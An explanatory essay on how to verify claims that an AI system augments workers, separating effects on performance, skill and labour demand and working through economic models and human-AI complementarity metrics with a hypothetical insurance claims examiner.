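# Verifying whether an AI system augments people

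## What is claimed when an AI system is said to augment people

Economists commonly sort the effects of a new technology on work into automation and augmentation. The US National Academies' report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) defines automation as machines taking over a task from workers, and augmentation as a technology enabling workers to do their job more effectively, do it to a higher standard, or do something that was not feasible before. For AI systems that take part in decisions, the distinction has to be slightly sharper, so automation here means that the AI does a task a person used to do, without a person deciding each case.

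Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist at Stanford, argued that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, whereas augmentation leaves them able to insist on a share of the value created. Sellers therefore have a reason to say that their products augment people, whatever the products do. *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), an agenda from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil-society groups together, warned of "unbacked claims of human complementarity or human augmentation". According to the agenda, organisations often made such claims while their technology displaced jobs or while they raised productivity by means such as invasive surveillance. Nobody had yet developed metrics for AI's effect on the availability, pay and quality of jobs, so the claims were hard to contradict.

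An augmentation claim is a statement that an AI system makes people better at their work, keeps them skilled or raises demand for them, instead of replacing them. Each part of that statement can be true while another is false.

### Three claims under one word

A claim about performance concerns the hours when the system is switched on: people do the task better with it than without it. A claim about skill concerns what those same people can do once someone takes the system away, which is their unassisted performance. A claim about demand concerns the labour market, where employers either want more of these workers, or pay more for what they know, or do not. (The term "pro-worker AI", as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define it, rests on a claim about the value of workers' expertise.)

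An AI system can improve people's performance while they use it but leave them less skilled without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students unrestricted use of generative AI while they practised mathematics. The students did better on the practice problems but worse than students who had never had the AI once it was taken away. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which summarises the experiment, adds that a tutor program with more structured help largely mitigated the harm. Both versions improved practice scores, so someone who looked only at those scores would have judged both successful.

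Employers see assisted performance every day, but it can be a poor measure of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, and a forecast based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from who asks, but the forecasting error is a problem for employers whatever its cause.

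Claims about performance and skill can also both be true while the effect on demand for people's work remains open. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the staged rollout of a conversational assistant. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and there was evidence that the assistant helped them learn. If the number of issues stays the same, 15% more per hour means about 13% fewer hours of work. If demand for support grows faster than output per agent, the employer needs more people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, productivity gains from AI in general can likewise raise or lower employment and wages, depending on how much demand for the output grows.

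Evidence from payroll records is mixed so far. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The paper describes these patterns without claiming that AI caused them.

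Demand for workers can hold up while one of their skills loses its market value. A 2017 forecast put the probability of computerisation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. As the National Academies report, US employment in that group grew by 19% over the next seven years. Yet the ability to do simple bookkeeping calculations, which once paid well, now earns almost no premium because software does them. Strong employment in an occupation is therefore poor evidence of what has happened to any particular skill within it. The lost premium, in turn, does not show that bookkeepers have forgotten how to calculate.

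London's taxi drivers kept their knowledge of the streets, and there are as many of them as ever, but their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber entered the market, with satellite navigation on every driver's phone. Meanwhile, the number of self-employed drivers without the traditional taxi credential rose steeply. The technology augmented these newcomers by letting them do work they could not have done before. *The Turing Transformation* argues more generally that one person's automation can be another's augmentation. A claim that an AI system augments people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, as well as whether it means their performance, their skill or demand for their work.

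Writers often move from one claim about augmentation to another without noticing. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analyses 3,364 patterns of interaction from the Anthropic Economic Index, a set of statistics on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. It classes 78.7% of interactions as augmentation, because the person went back and forth with the AI or used it to learn, and 21.3% as automation, because the person handed the task over. The paper concludes that people at present overwhelmingly use AI "to enhance human work rather than replace it", and that the figures challenge talk of AI as a "job killer". But the figures only describe how people interacted with the AI. If someone asks for three rounds of corrections to a letter, that counts as augmentation even if the letter is no better than the one they would have written alone, or their employer no longer needs a person to write letters.

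### An example: the claims examiner

A hypothetical insurance company employs examiners who decide whether to pay claims. It buys a program that reads each claim file and recommends "pay" or "refuse". The examiner sees the recommendation and decides.

Three parties influence what happens next. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI system and places it on the market, here a software firm. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the workflow around it, here the insurer. The user is the examiner.

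The developer can change the model, the data it learns from, and whether the screen shows only "refuse" or also the policy clause that the claim seems to break. It also chooses the default settings and sends out updates. The insurer can change nearly everything around the program. It decides how many examiners to hire, how many claims each must close in a day, whether the recommendation appears before or after the examiner has read the file, and whether an examiner who disagrees must write a justification. It can also let the program settle small claims without an examiner. The examiner has less freedom, but can read the file first and treat the recommendation as a second opinion, or read the recommendation first and skim the file for something that supports it.

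Suppose two insurers buy the same version. In one office, each examiner gets 30 claims in an eight-hour day, about 16 minutes apiece, and records a view before the recommendation appears. In the other, each examiner gets 300 claims, or 96 seconds apiece, and the recommendation is already filled in. The developer gave both insurers a brochure claiming that the system "augments your examiners". A person decides each case in both offices, so neither has automated the decision under the definition above, though the second has come close to doing so in practice.

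### What verification needs beyond the claim

The developer can claim in a brochure that the program augments examiners without having tested it. To verify the claim, someone must specify what they would measure, what they would compare it against, who would run the test, and exactly what they would be testing.

The quantity comes first because the three claims need different ones. For performance, it might be the share of insurance claims that an examiner decides correctly, which requires an agreed standard of correctness, such as a senior panel's verdict or the outcome on appeal. For skill, it is the same share measured with the program switched off, after the examiner has worked with it for months. For demand, it is the number of examiners the insurer employs, or their pay. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) states that no established framework exists for quantifying automation against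 augmentation, and proposes a five-level scale of human agency, from H1 to H5. The paper treats H3 to H5 as augmentation, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. The scale is useful for sorting tasks by how much human involvement suits them, but it would not show whether the insurer's examiners decide any better, because a program can need constant human attention and still make the human worse.

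A measured result means little without a comparison. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides a sound example for skill. The experimenters randomly assigned 191 people to solve fraction problems with an AI assistant and 163 to solve the same problems without one. After 15 problems, they removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three additional problems. The group that had been given the assistant did worse. Without the other group, the experimenters could not have separated the effect of the assistant from the effects of practice or boredom.

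Whether an AI system appears to improve people's performance can depend on the comparison chosen. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with an AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. A seller could truthfully advertise a gain of 14 percentage points over people alone, even though people with the AI were 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

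One reason the seller should not control the test is that it could get a favorable result without falsifying anything. The developer of the claims program, for example, could pick the type of claim the program handles best, recruit examiners in their first month on the job, and stop the test before any loss of skill appeared. A certificate here means a statement by a party other than the seller that a named thing passed a named test under stated conditions.

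The "named thing" in the example could be at least three things. It could be the model, which is the trained software that turns a claim file into a recommendation. It could be the product, which is the model together with the screens, defaults and instructions that the developer ships with it. Or it could be the deployment, which is a system together with its settings, task, users and workload in one workplace. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) proposed an early framework for judging AI by the labour demand it creates and displaces, and applied it to specific types of AI systems, a broader category than any of these.

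Figures from Anthropic give some idea of how much the choice matters. Anthropic (2025) compared use of its Claude models through its own chat application with use through the API, the interface that other organisations' software uses to call the models. By the same style-of-interaction measure as before, 77% of the API records showed automation and 12% augmentation, while the split in the chat application was nearly even. Customers bring different work to the two routes, so the gap cannot be attributed to the route alone, and the measure has the weakness already described. Still, a label on the models would have to cover both patterns of use.

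### Who would rely on a verified label

The insurer, as a buyer, would care mostly about the claim about performance. The examiners' union would care more about skill and demand, and might want the label written into an agreement before the program arrives. An insurance regulator might want to know whether the examiner adds anything to the decision or merely signs it. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) address much the same audience, offering recommendations for companies that create and use AI and suggested uses for policymakers, labour organisations and workers. They count a boost to worker productivity as a sign of opportunity, but caution that such boosts can deepen inequality.

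Governments have the most money at stake in whether a system augments people. The Hamilton Project, the economic policy programme at Brookings that published the paper on pro-worker AI, recommends steering grants towards such systems, running prize competitions for them and evening out the tax treatment of workers and equipment. *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. It reports a calculation by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo that, with the current tax system otherwise unchanged, the best tax on automation would be 10.15%, so that a firm would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than that. Unlike evening out the general rates, an automation tax would need something like a label for each system, because the tax office would have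 to tell a program that replaces an insurer's examiners from one that assists them, and the insurer would have a financial interest in the answer.

The people who build the systems offer little guidance. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, point out that the chief executives of the leading US AI companies disagree on whether their products will substitute for human labour or complement it, and argue that any policy fixed in advance on one view is unacceptably fragile. A government could tie its rules to measured effects instead of forecasts, but it would then have to say what it had measured. If an independent tester finds that examiners in the first office, with 16 minutes a claim, decide better with the program and keep their skill, the finding plainly holds for that office in that period. But the developer will want to advertise it, and the second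 insurer will want to cite it. Which of the model, the product and the deployment, if any, can be labelled "augmenting"?

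## Augmentation as an effect on the demand for workers

Economists have worked out the claim about demand in more detail than the claims about performance and skill. Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", where "valuable" refers to what the labour market will pay. They use "expertise" to mean know-how for a particular task, which earns a good wage only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both stop people from colliding, but in the US crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while a controller needs years of study followed by thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

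A tool can therefore make workers far more productive and still lower their pay, if it makes their know-how less necessary or less rare.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, and take most of their examples from the electrician's trade.

| Category | What the technology does | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
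| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers more effective at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper replacing a hand tool | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes existing machines better, cheaper or faster | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Takes over tasks from workers | Robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets workers do tasks that used to need someone else's expertise | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
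| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic cabling | Up | Yes |

Neither of the two categories with "augmenting" in their names counts as clearly pro-worker. An electrician with a better cable stripper finishes more installations in a day, but if the price of an installation falls faster than output rises, the electrician earns less. A cable-laying robot is worse for electricians, because even if cheap installation greatly increased demand, the robots would do the extra work. The oximeter has mixed effects on workers. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to require a phlebotomist to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician can do it alone, which makes the technician more valuable and the other workers' skills less scarce.

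New tasks avoid this problem because nobody is yet selling the expertise they require. When buildings began to need data networks, someone had to learn to plan, install and maintain them, and there were no established network installers to undercut. The skill must also be scarce. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues regard these as closer to "more work" than to "new work", because plenty of people could already do them or quickly learn, and the pay was therefore low.

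A tool's category can also change over time, even if the software doesn't. One of the paper's hypothetical tools, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. The paper calls it unequivocally pro-worker because, in the example, almost nobody does that job yet. It acknowledges that today's trainees will be the incumbents in a few years, and that they may resent a second version that makes it even easier for others to join them. By then the original version would have much the same effect, so it would have changed from a new task-creating technology into an expertise-levelling one.

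The real products in the paper are no easier to classify. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has an assistant that reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but acknowledge that there are no data to assess its effect on wages. They tentatively approve of a search tool at the US patent office, provided examiners use it to make deeper comparisons than they could before. If they only do the same work faster, the tool may simply save labour.

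They compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results, with the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers. They call the first potentially pro-worker and say that the second is not, though they guess that the two use similar technology. They attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They also cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion for surveillance. An inspector who examined only the software would struggle to tell which of the two was potentially pro-worker.

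### Gans's objections

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that the definition's two requirements can conflict. A technology must expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill can lower its price. Gans compares such tools to schools. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and mass education eroded their advantage. Under the five categories, education is expertise-levelling and so only ambiguously pro-worker. Gans doubts that the paper's authors, who are educators themselves, believe this.

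A technology can meet both halves of the definition, because demand for a skill can grow faster than the supply of people who have it. The title "data scientist", for example, dates from 2008, and by 2024 the US had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that a technology can fail their definition and still be good for society. But the comparison with schools shows that the definition is far from what most people would understand by "pro-worker", because a certifier who applied it faithfully would have to withhold the label from literacy classes.

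Gans also argues that nobody can be sure in advance which category a tool will fall into, which is a stronger objection to the idea of a certificate than his other one. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, supports him with the history of cash machines. People expected the machines to wipe out bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Gans and AEI both aim the argument at government efforts to promote pro-worker AI, but it applies equally to anyone asked to certify a product before it has been in use for years.

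Acemoglu and colleagues describe a classroom tool that is a good test of both objections, and that some of them are developing with other experts. The tool would use pupils' quiz answers and live input from the classroom to work out what each pupil finds difficult, then suggest how to group the class and what to teach each group, though the teacher could ignore the suggestions. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the tool pro-worker because teachers would take on more sophisticated and possibly novel tasks, and would need new expertise to use it well. They add that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers", since the method would work better with extra staff to supervise the groups.

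Gans hopes for much the same, but points out that the tool may instead allow more people to teach effectively, which would make it expertise-levelling. Much of an experienced teacher's skill is in seeing where each pupil is stuck. If the software can do this for novices, pupils in places short of good teachers could gain a great deal, but experience would command a smaller premium. Which outcome occurs depends on whom schools are allowed to hire and whether they have the budget for more teachers. The developers plan to evaluate the tool in a large Indian state, and later in Kenya and Nigeria. A trial could show fairly soon whether pupils learn more, but the effect on teachers' jobs and pay would emerge only over years of hiring, and could differ between the three countries.

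### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

In *Do we want less automation?*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argued that automation and augmentation "are not polar opposites", because automating some tasks can augment labour elsewhere. Their longer paper, *The Turing Transformation*, is the source of the London taxi driver example and uses a simple model to show how this could happen.

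In the model, a job consists of two tasks, and neither is worth anything without the other. Task 1 needs a rare skill and task 2 does not. Every worker has two hours. A skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces output worth 1. Unskilled workers are so slow at task 1 that no firm hires them, and they earn *w* an hour elsewhere. Then an AI becomes available that does task 1 at a cost of *c* per unit of output. Any worker can now spend both hours on task 2, although splitting the job between person and machine loses a share β of the output. After paying for the AI, each worker produces

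2(1 − β)(1 − *c*).

Suppose that *w* is 0.3, β is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2. Before the AI, an unskilled worker earned 0.6 for two hours and a skilled worker at most 1. Afterwards each produces 1.12, and can earn that much if firms have to compete for workers. The unskilled workers have then gained the most, although the AI automated the skilled workers' speciality.

An AI that diagnoses illness would automate the central skill of the 760,000 physicians and surgeons who worked in the US in 2021, but it might augment some of the 3 million registered nurses by letting them take on work that they cannot do now. Computers and the internet also look like augmentation, because they did many things that no person could do. They mostly benefited people who were already well paid, and computers displaced workers in routine clerical, bookkeeping and manufacturing jobs.

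Acemoglu and colleagues and Agrawal and his co-authors disagree less than their labels suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues would class the diagnostic tool as expertise-levelling, with gains for nurses and losses for some doctors. They decline to call ride-hailing apps pro-worker because the apps lowered established drivers' wages, while Agrawal and his co-authors treat the opportunities for newcomers as the main result. Two certifiers could therefore agree on every figure and still issue opposite labels if they prioritized different workers' earnings.

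*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) is less hopeful, and traces workers' loss of bargaining power to who owns the knowledge they work with. An employer cannot own the knowledge in an employee's head, so it has to keep paying for it. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it. The trap is that workers who have lost their bargaining power may then lose the political influence they would need to obtain a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thinks the market pushes firms towards this trap because labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and because replacing a person with a machine on a known task is easier to test than redesigning the whole business.

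In the two-task model, AI can also leave workers no better off, or worse off. Acemoglu's version assumes that every worker already has the rare skill, so there is no excluded group to benefit, and adopting an AI lowers wages if the AI is expensive or if splitting the job wastes enough output. With the numbers above, a seller without competitors could also take the unskilled workers' whole gain by raising its price from 0.2 to about 0.57, which would return their wage to 0.6. *The Turing Transformation* leaves open whether the owners of AI will have that much market power.

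*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) rejects the distinction between automation and augmentation as "conceptually vague" and "empirically undertested". It blames long-standing economic incentives for automation, and how societies distribute the resulting wealth, more than the goal of imitating people. The paper may be too dismissive of the distinction as a way to describe tasks, since one can usually see whether a robot or an electrician is laying the cable. But the distinction is a poor guide to who will earn more in all the cases above.

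### The same program in two markets

Jet engines let a pilot fly many more passenger-miles per hour. Airlines could have carried the same number of passengers with fewer pilots, but, as Brynjolfsson notes, demand for air travel grew so much that they employed more. Whether that happens in a given market depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price changes.

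Consider a firm that examines claims on behalf of insurers and charges a fee for each one. It installs the claims program from the earlier example, which cuts the labour needed per claim by 20%. Labour is the firm's only cost, wages stay the same, and the firm passes on the saving in full, so its fee also falls by 20%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, the number of claims it handles is multiplied by 0.8^(−ε). Total hours of work are the labour per claim times the number of claims, so they are multiplied by

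0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε).

With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm handles about 12% more claims, too few to offset the labour saved, and hours fall by about 11%. With an elasticity of 2, it handles 56% more claims and hours rise by 25%. With an elasticity of 1, hours stay the same. The program is identical in all three cases and saves the same number of minutes per claim, so an evaluation of people and AI working together, like the kind Haupt and Brynjolfsson have proposed, could produce the same score in each market.

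The firm's pricing can also reverse the result. Suppose the elasticity is 2 but the firm keeps half the saving as profit, so the fee falls by only 10%. It then handles about 23% more claims, and hours fall by about 1% instead of rising by 25%. Partnership on AI gives the same two conditions in its guidelines for a product to require more labour after AI arrives. The firm must share its productivity gains with customers through lower prices or better quality, and customers must want to buy sufficiently more. It adds that firms are less likely to share their gains where there is a monopoly.

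Even a 25% rise in hours might mislead if measured only at this firm. Some of the extra claims would probably have gone to rival firms, whose examiners would lose work. Under the guidelines, assessors should therefore consider a system's effects on competitors, suppliers and clients too. Klinova and Korinek also include the demand for labour that arises because productivity gains make society richer. All this is relevant to whether AI helps workers, but little of it concerns the program the certifier was asked to examine.

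### What could still be checked

Under Partnership on AI's guidelines, a system complements a group of workers if demand for their labour can reasonably be expected to rise when the system becomes cheaper to use, and is a substitute if demand is likely to fall. Partnership on AI keeps this definition separate from "labor-augmenting technology", which it describes as increasingly "a loose marketing term". For the claims firm, the test gives opposite answers at elasticities of 0.5 and 2. It defines the question well, but the assessor has to forecast the market to answer it.

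The guidelines also contain a checklist of ten signals that a system may benefit workers and eighteen that it may harm them. An assessor marks a signal as present unless its likelihood is zero, and the guidelines forbid offsetting harms to one group against benefits to another. They describe the signals as early indicators, not guarantees. The checklist can help a union prepare for negotiations by showing risks that a single score would hide, but it cannot determine whether a system passes or fails. One signal flags systems that eliminate more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by importance. If the claims program saves its 20% by taking over enough tasks to exceed that threshold, it is flagged even in the market where examiners' hours rise by a quarter.

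It is much easier to check whether an employer has kept a promise. According to the guidelines, the organisations that use AI have most of the power to share gains, because they set wages, hours and staffing. A deployer could commit to keeping the same number of examiners for two years, or to not cutting their pay, and an auditor could verify this from payroll records. It could also commit to maintaining workers' share of revenue, which the guidelines suggest calculating without the pay of top executives. Under the guidelines, a stable or growing share after an AI system arrives counts as a very strong signal that the system is spreading prosperity.

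These promises can conflict. If the claims firm has the same number of claims to handle, it could keep all its examiners and shorten their week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay. Its labour cost per claim would then be unchanged, so it would have no saving to use to lower its fee and attract more business. Customers, owners and workers cannot all receive the same 20% time saving, so a commitment has to specify who gets it. It should also specify whether it covers contractors, because otherwise the firm could keep its promise to employees by dropping its contractors.

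The guidelines encourage developers to require such practices in their sales contracts. This would give developers some influence over what happens after installation, provided they were willing to enforce the contracts against their customers.

Even if the firm kept its promise, that would not prove that the program had raised demand for examiners. The firm might have been growing anyway, or might be paying people it no longer needs. To attribute the change to the program, someone would have to compare the firm with similar firms that did not install it, and also track employment at its rivals. Such a study could give good evidence about one market over one period, but the next firm to buy the program might face a different elasticity of demand.

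Inspecting an AI system therefore cannot establish its effect on the demand for workers. Inspection can show which tasks the system takes over and which it makes possible, but the effect on jobs and pay also depends on prices, competitors, the supply of skills and the employer's decisions. An outside auditor could certify that a particular firm employed at least as many examiners, at no lower pay, for two years after installing the system. That certificate would apply only to the employer, so the developer could not honestly present it as a claim about the product.

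## How to measure whether a person and an AI do better together

Testing whether examiners decide better with the claims program is easier than finding out whether insurers will want more examiners, which requires a market forecast. The tester needs cases with known correct answers and must measure how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the person does with the AI's help. Researchers often call the person with the AI a "team", though the person usually makes the final decision.

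### Three losses and two gains

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) expresses each result as a loss, the average error over all cases, so a lower loss is better. When examiners decide whether to pay claims, a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, so the loss is the error rate. When people estimate a quantity, the error on each case can be the distance between the estimate and the true figure.

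The augmentation gain compares the team with the person alone:

augmentation gain = L(person) − L(team)

The complementarity gain compares the team with whichever of the two does better alone:

complementarity gain = min[L(person), L(AI)] − L(team)

Many papers reduce the second formula to a yes-or-no measure called complementary team performance (CTP). A team achieves CTP if its loss is strictly lower than both the person's and the AI's. The measure doesn't distinguish small improvements from large ones.

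Two workflows can rank in opposite orders on the two gains. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Everyone saw facts such as the size and the city, and about half also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have. The AI alone was off by $163,080 on average.

| | Person alone | With the AI | Augmentation gain | Complementarity gain |
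|---|---|---|---|---|
| No photograph | $251,282 | $160,095 | $91,187 | $2,985 |
| Photograph | $200,510 | $148,009 | $52,501 | $15,071 |

People with the photograph made better estimates both alone and with the AI, yet their augmentation gain was more than 40% smaller. Badly informed people have more to gain from an AI, so a large augmentation gain may mostly show how poor the starting point was. The complementarity gain was larger with the photograph, because these people knew something that the AI did not. (Without the photograph it was small enough to be chance.)

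### The claims program on 100 claims

Suppose that a senior panel has settled the correct decision on 100 insurance claims. The examiner and the program each decide all of them separately, with these results:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Examiner right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Examiner wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The examiner alone gets 80 claims right and the program alone gets 85. If the examiner then gets 83 right with the program's help, the augmentation gain is 3 and the complementarity gain is −2. This is the same pattern as with the fake hotel reviews, where people did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. If the examiner gets 88 right with the program, the augmentation gain is 8 and the complementarity gain is 3, so the team achieves CTP.

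The examiner and the program disagree on 25 claims. An examiner who always accepted the program's answer would get 15 of these right and score 85, so the examiner must get at least 16 right to beat the program. A score of 88 requires 18 right, assuming the examiner never overturns an answer on which the two agree. For example, the examiner could overrule the program nine times, rightly in six cases and wrongly in three, and accept its answer in the other 16, rightly in 12 and wrongly in four. The complementarity gain is then the right overrulings minus the wrong ones, 6 − 3 = 3. The augmentation gain is the right acceptances minus the wrong ones, 12 − 4 = 8.

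Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on, it does better than either alone if and only if the person is right more often than wrong both when overruling the AI and when deferring to it.

The framework has been applied to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. Three of the doctor-AI teams did better than both the doctors alone and the AI alone. The team in a study of knee MRI scans did not. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, so the augmentation gain was about 1 percentage point and the complementarity gain was about −3. The radiologists overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

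In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the doctors, who seem to have deferred to it too little. The radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, but accepted the AI's correction in only 46 of the 284 where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The other three failures have the same pattern. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they are evidence against the explanation those researchers give, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

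### How much better the two could do

If someone could always tell which of the two to believe, the examiner and the program would get 95 of the 100 claims right, missing only the five on which both are wrong. Hemmer and colleagues measure this room for improvement as the complementarity potential. The total potential is every error of the better partner, here the program's 15. It has two parts:

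- The inherent potential is the ten claims that the examiner gets right and the program gets wrong. The team can realise it by choosing well between the two answers.
- The collaborative potential is the five claims that both get wrong. The team can realise it only by reaching an answer that neither had alone.

The collaborative part is attainable. In a study of bowel endoscopy, doctors reached the right diagnosis 245 times after both they and the AI had initially been wrong, though they also reached a wrong one 173 times after both had been right.

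A score of 88 beats the program by three claims, which is 30% of the inherent potential and 20% of the total. Hemmer and colleagues also report the share of the inherent potential that a team realises before subtracting its wrong overrulings. The examiner rightly overruled the program on six of a possible ten claims, so that share is 60%, and the three wrong overrulings are recorded separately as a negative figure. A seller could therefore advertise the same score as 60%, 30% or 20% of the potential, so a certificate that quoted a percentage would have to specify the measure used.

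The solo scores do not determine the inherent potential. If an examiner gets 80 of 100 answers right and a program gets 85, they could have as few as 65 correct answers in common, and choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would then score 100. They could also have all 80 in common, in which case the examiner would be right only where the program was also right, and the inherent potential would be zero.

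Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap with 144 people who had to identify distorted images. They trained two AI models and picked 15 images on which each model made four mistakes, an error rate of 26.7%. One model tended to fail on the images that people also found hard, and the other was trained to get more of those right. People in both groups were wrong about 30% of the time when working alone. They were wrong 24.7% of the time with the first model and 14.6% with the second. The choice of images favored the second model, which had the higher error rate on the full test set. But the comparison still shows that one model can help people more than another without being more accurate.

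AI models probably do not err in different enough places from people without special training. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on real-world forecasting questions, current models' errors naturally overlapped too much with people's, and that prompting the models to err in different places had little effect.

Even when a person and an AI could do better together, the person needs some way to tell when to believe the AI. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had 110 people judge which of four colours was the most common in a moving field of dots. Alone, they were right 55% of the time. They then saw the answer of one of five AIs, with a confidence rating. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People working with these four were right between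 67% and 78% of the time. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time, so a buyer comparing accuracy alone would have ranked it last. But its confidence was a very good guide to whether its answers were right, and people working with it also reached 78%.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a much stricter test, in which the team must do better than a perfect choice between its members' two answers. On the 100 claims, it would need to get more than 95 right. The paper proves that a team that always adopts one of its members' answers can never pass, however well it chooses. People estimating house prices could still pass, because a figure between two estimates may be closer to the truth than either. But for pay-or-refuse decisions, the examiner would have to overturn wrong answers that the program had also given. The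 figure of 95 is useful as a ceiling, but as a pass mark it would fail even an examiner who always knew when to trust the program.

### When the model improves

Suppose the developer releases a better model that gets 96 of the 100 claims right. The examiner still gets 80 right alone, but gets 93 right with the new model. The augmentation gain rises from 8 to 13, and the insurer makes five more correct decisions than with the old model. But the complementarity gain falls from 3 to −3, and the team no longer achieves CTP.

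When the program makes only four errors, the examiner can correct at most four decisions, and wrongly overruling the program a few times can cancel that gain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar limit from a mathematical model, a level of AI capability above which it is best to leave the person out.

A certificate based on CTP would therefore pass the old version and fail the new one, even though customers get better decisions from the new one. This would give the developer a reason to keep selling the weaker model. A certificate based on the augmentation gain would favour the new version, but it would not show that the examiner and the program together now do worse than the program alone.

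### Averages and individuals

An insurer employs many examiners, and averaging their scores can show a gain from teamwork where there is none. Suppose that half the examiners score 70 alone and the other half 90, for an average of 80, and that the program scores 85. The weaker examiners copy the program and score 85. The stronger ones ignore it and score 90. The average with the program is 87.5, higher than the examiners' 80 and the program's 85, so the group achieves CTP with a complementarity gain of 2.5. Yet no examiner scored higher with the program than the better of the two scored alone. The insurer could get the same result by letting the program decide the weaker examiners' claims.

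*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment that looked for this effect. In each of many periods, 69 participants decided how much of a product to order for a shop. The score was profit as a share of what the shop would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over. People who saw only the recommendation of a standard ordering formula averaged 0.466. A large language model using the same formula without a person averaged 0.482. People who saw the model's recommendation and its reasoning averaged 0.534. The average complementarity gain, measured against the better of the other two conditions on each of the three ordering problems, was about 0.05, or 10%.

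Measuring whether an individual gained would require their scores on the same problem with and without the model. But people who have already played a problem know what is coming, so each participant faced each problem in only one condition. Baek and colleagues therefore used the spread of scores in the separate groups to calculate the minimum share of people who must have gained.

Take any score *t*. Suppose that 70% of people would get *t* or less from the better of their own solo effort and the model's, but only 40% of people get *t* or less when they work with the model. Then at least 30% of people must have moved from *t* or below to above it, whoever they were. The bound comes from the value of *t* at which this gap is widest:

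share who gain ≥ max over *t* of [*F*ₐ(*t*) − *F*ᵦ(*t*)]

Here *F*ₐ(*t*) is the share of people for whom the better solo result is *t* or less, and *F*ᵦ(*t*) is the share who score *t* or less with the model.

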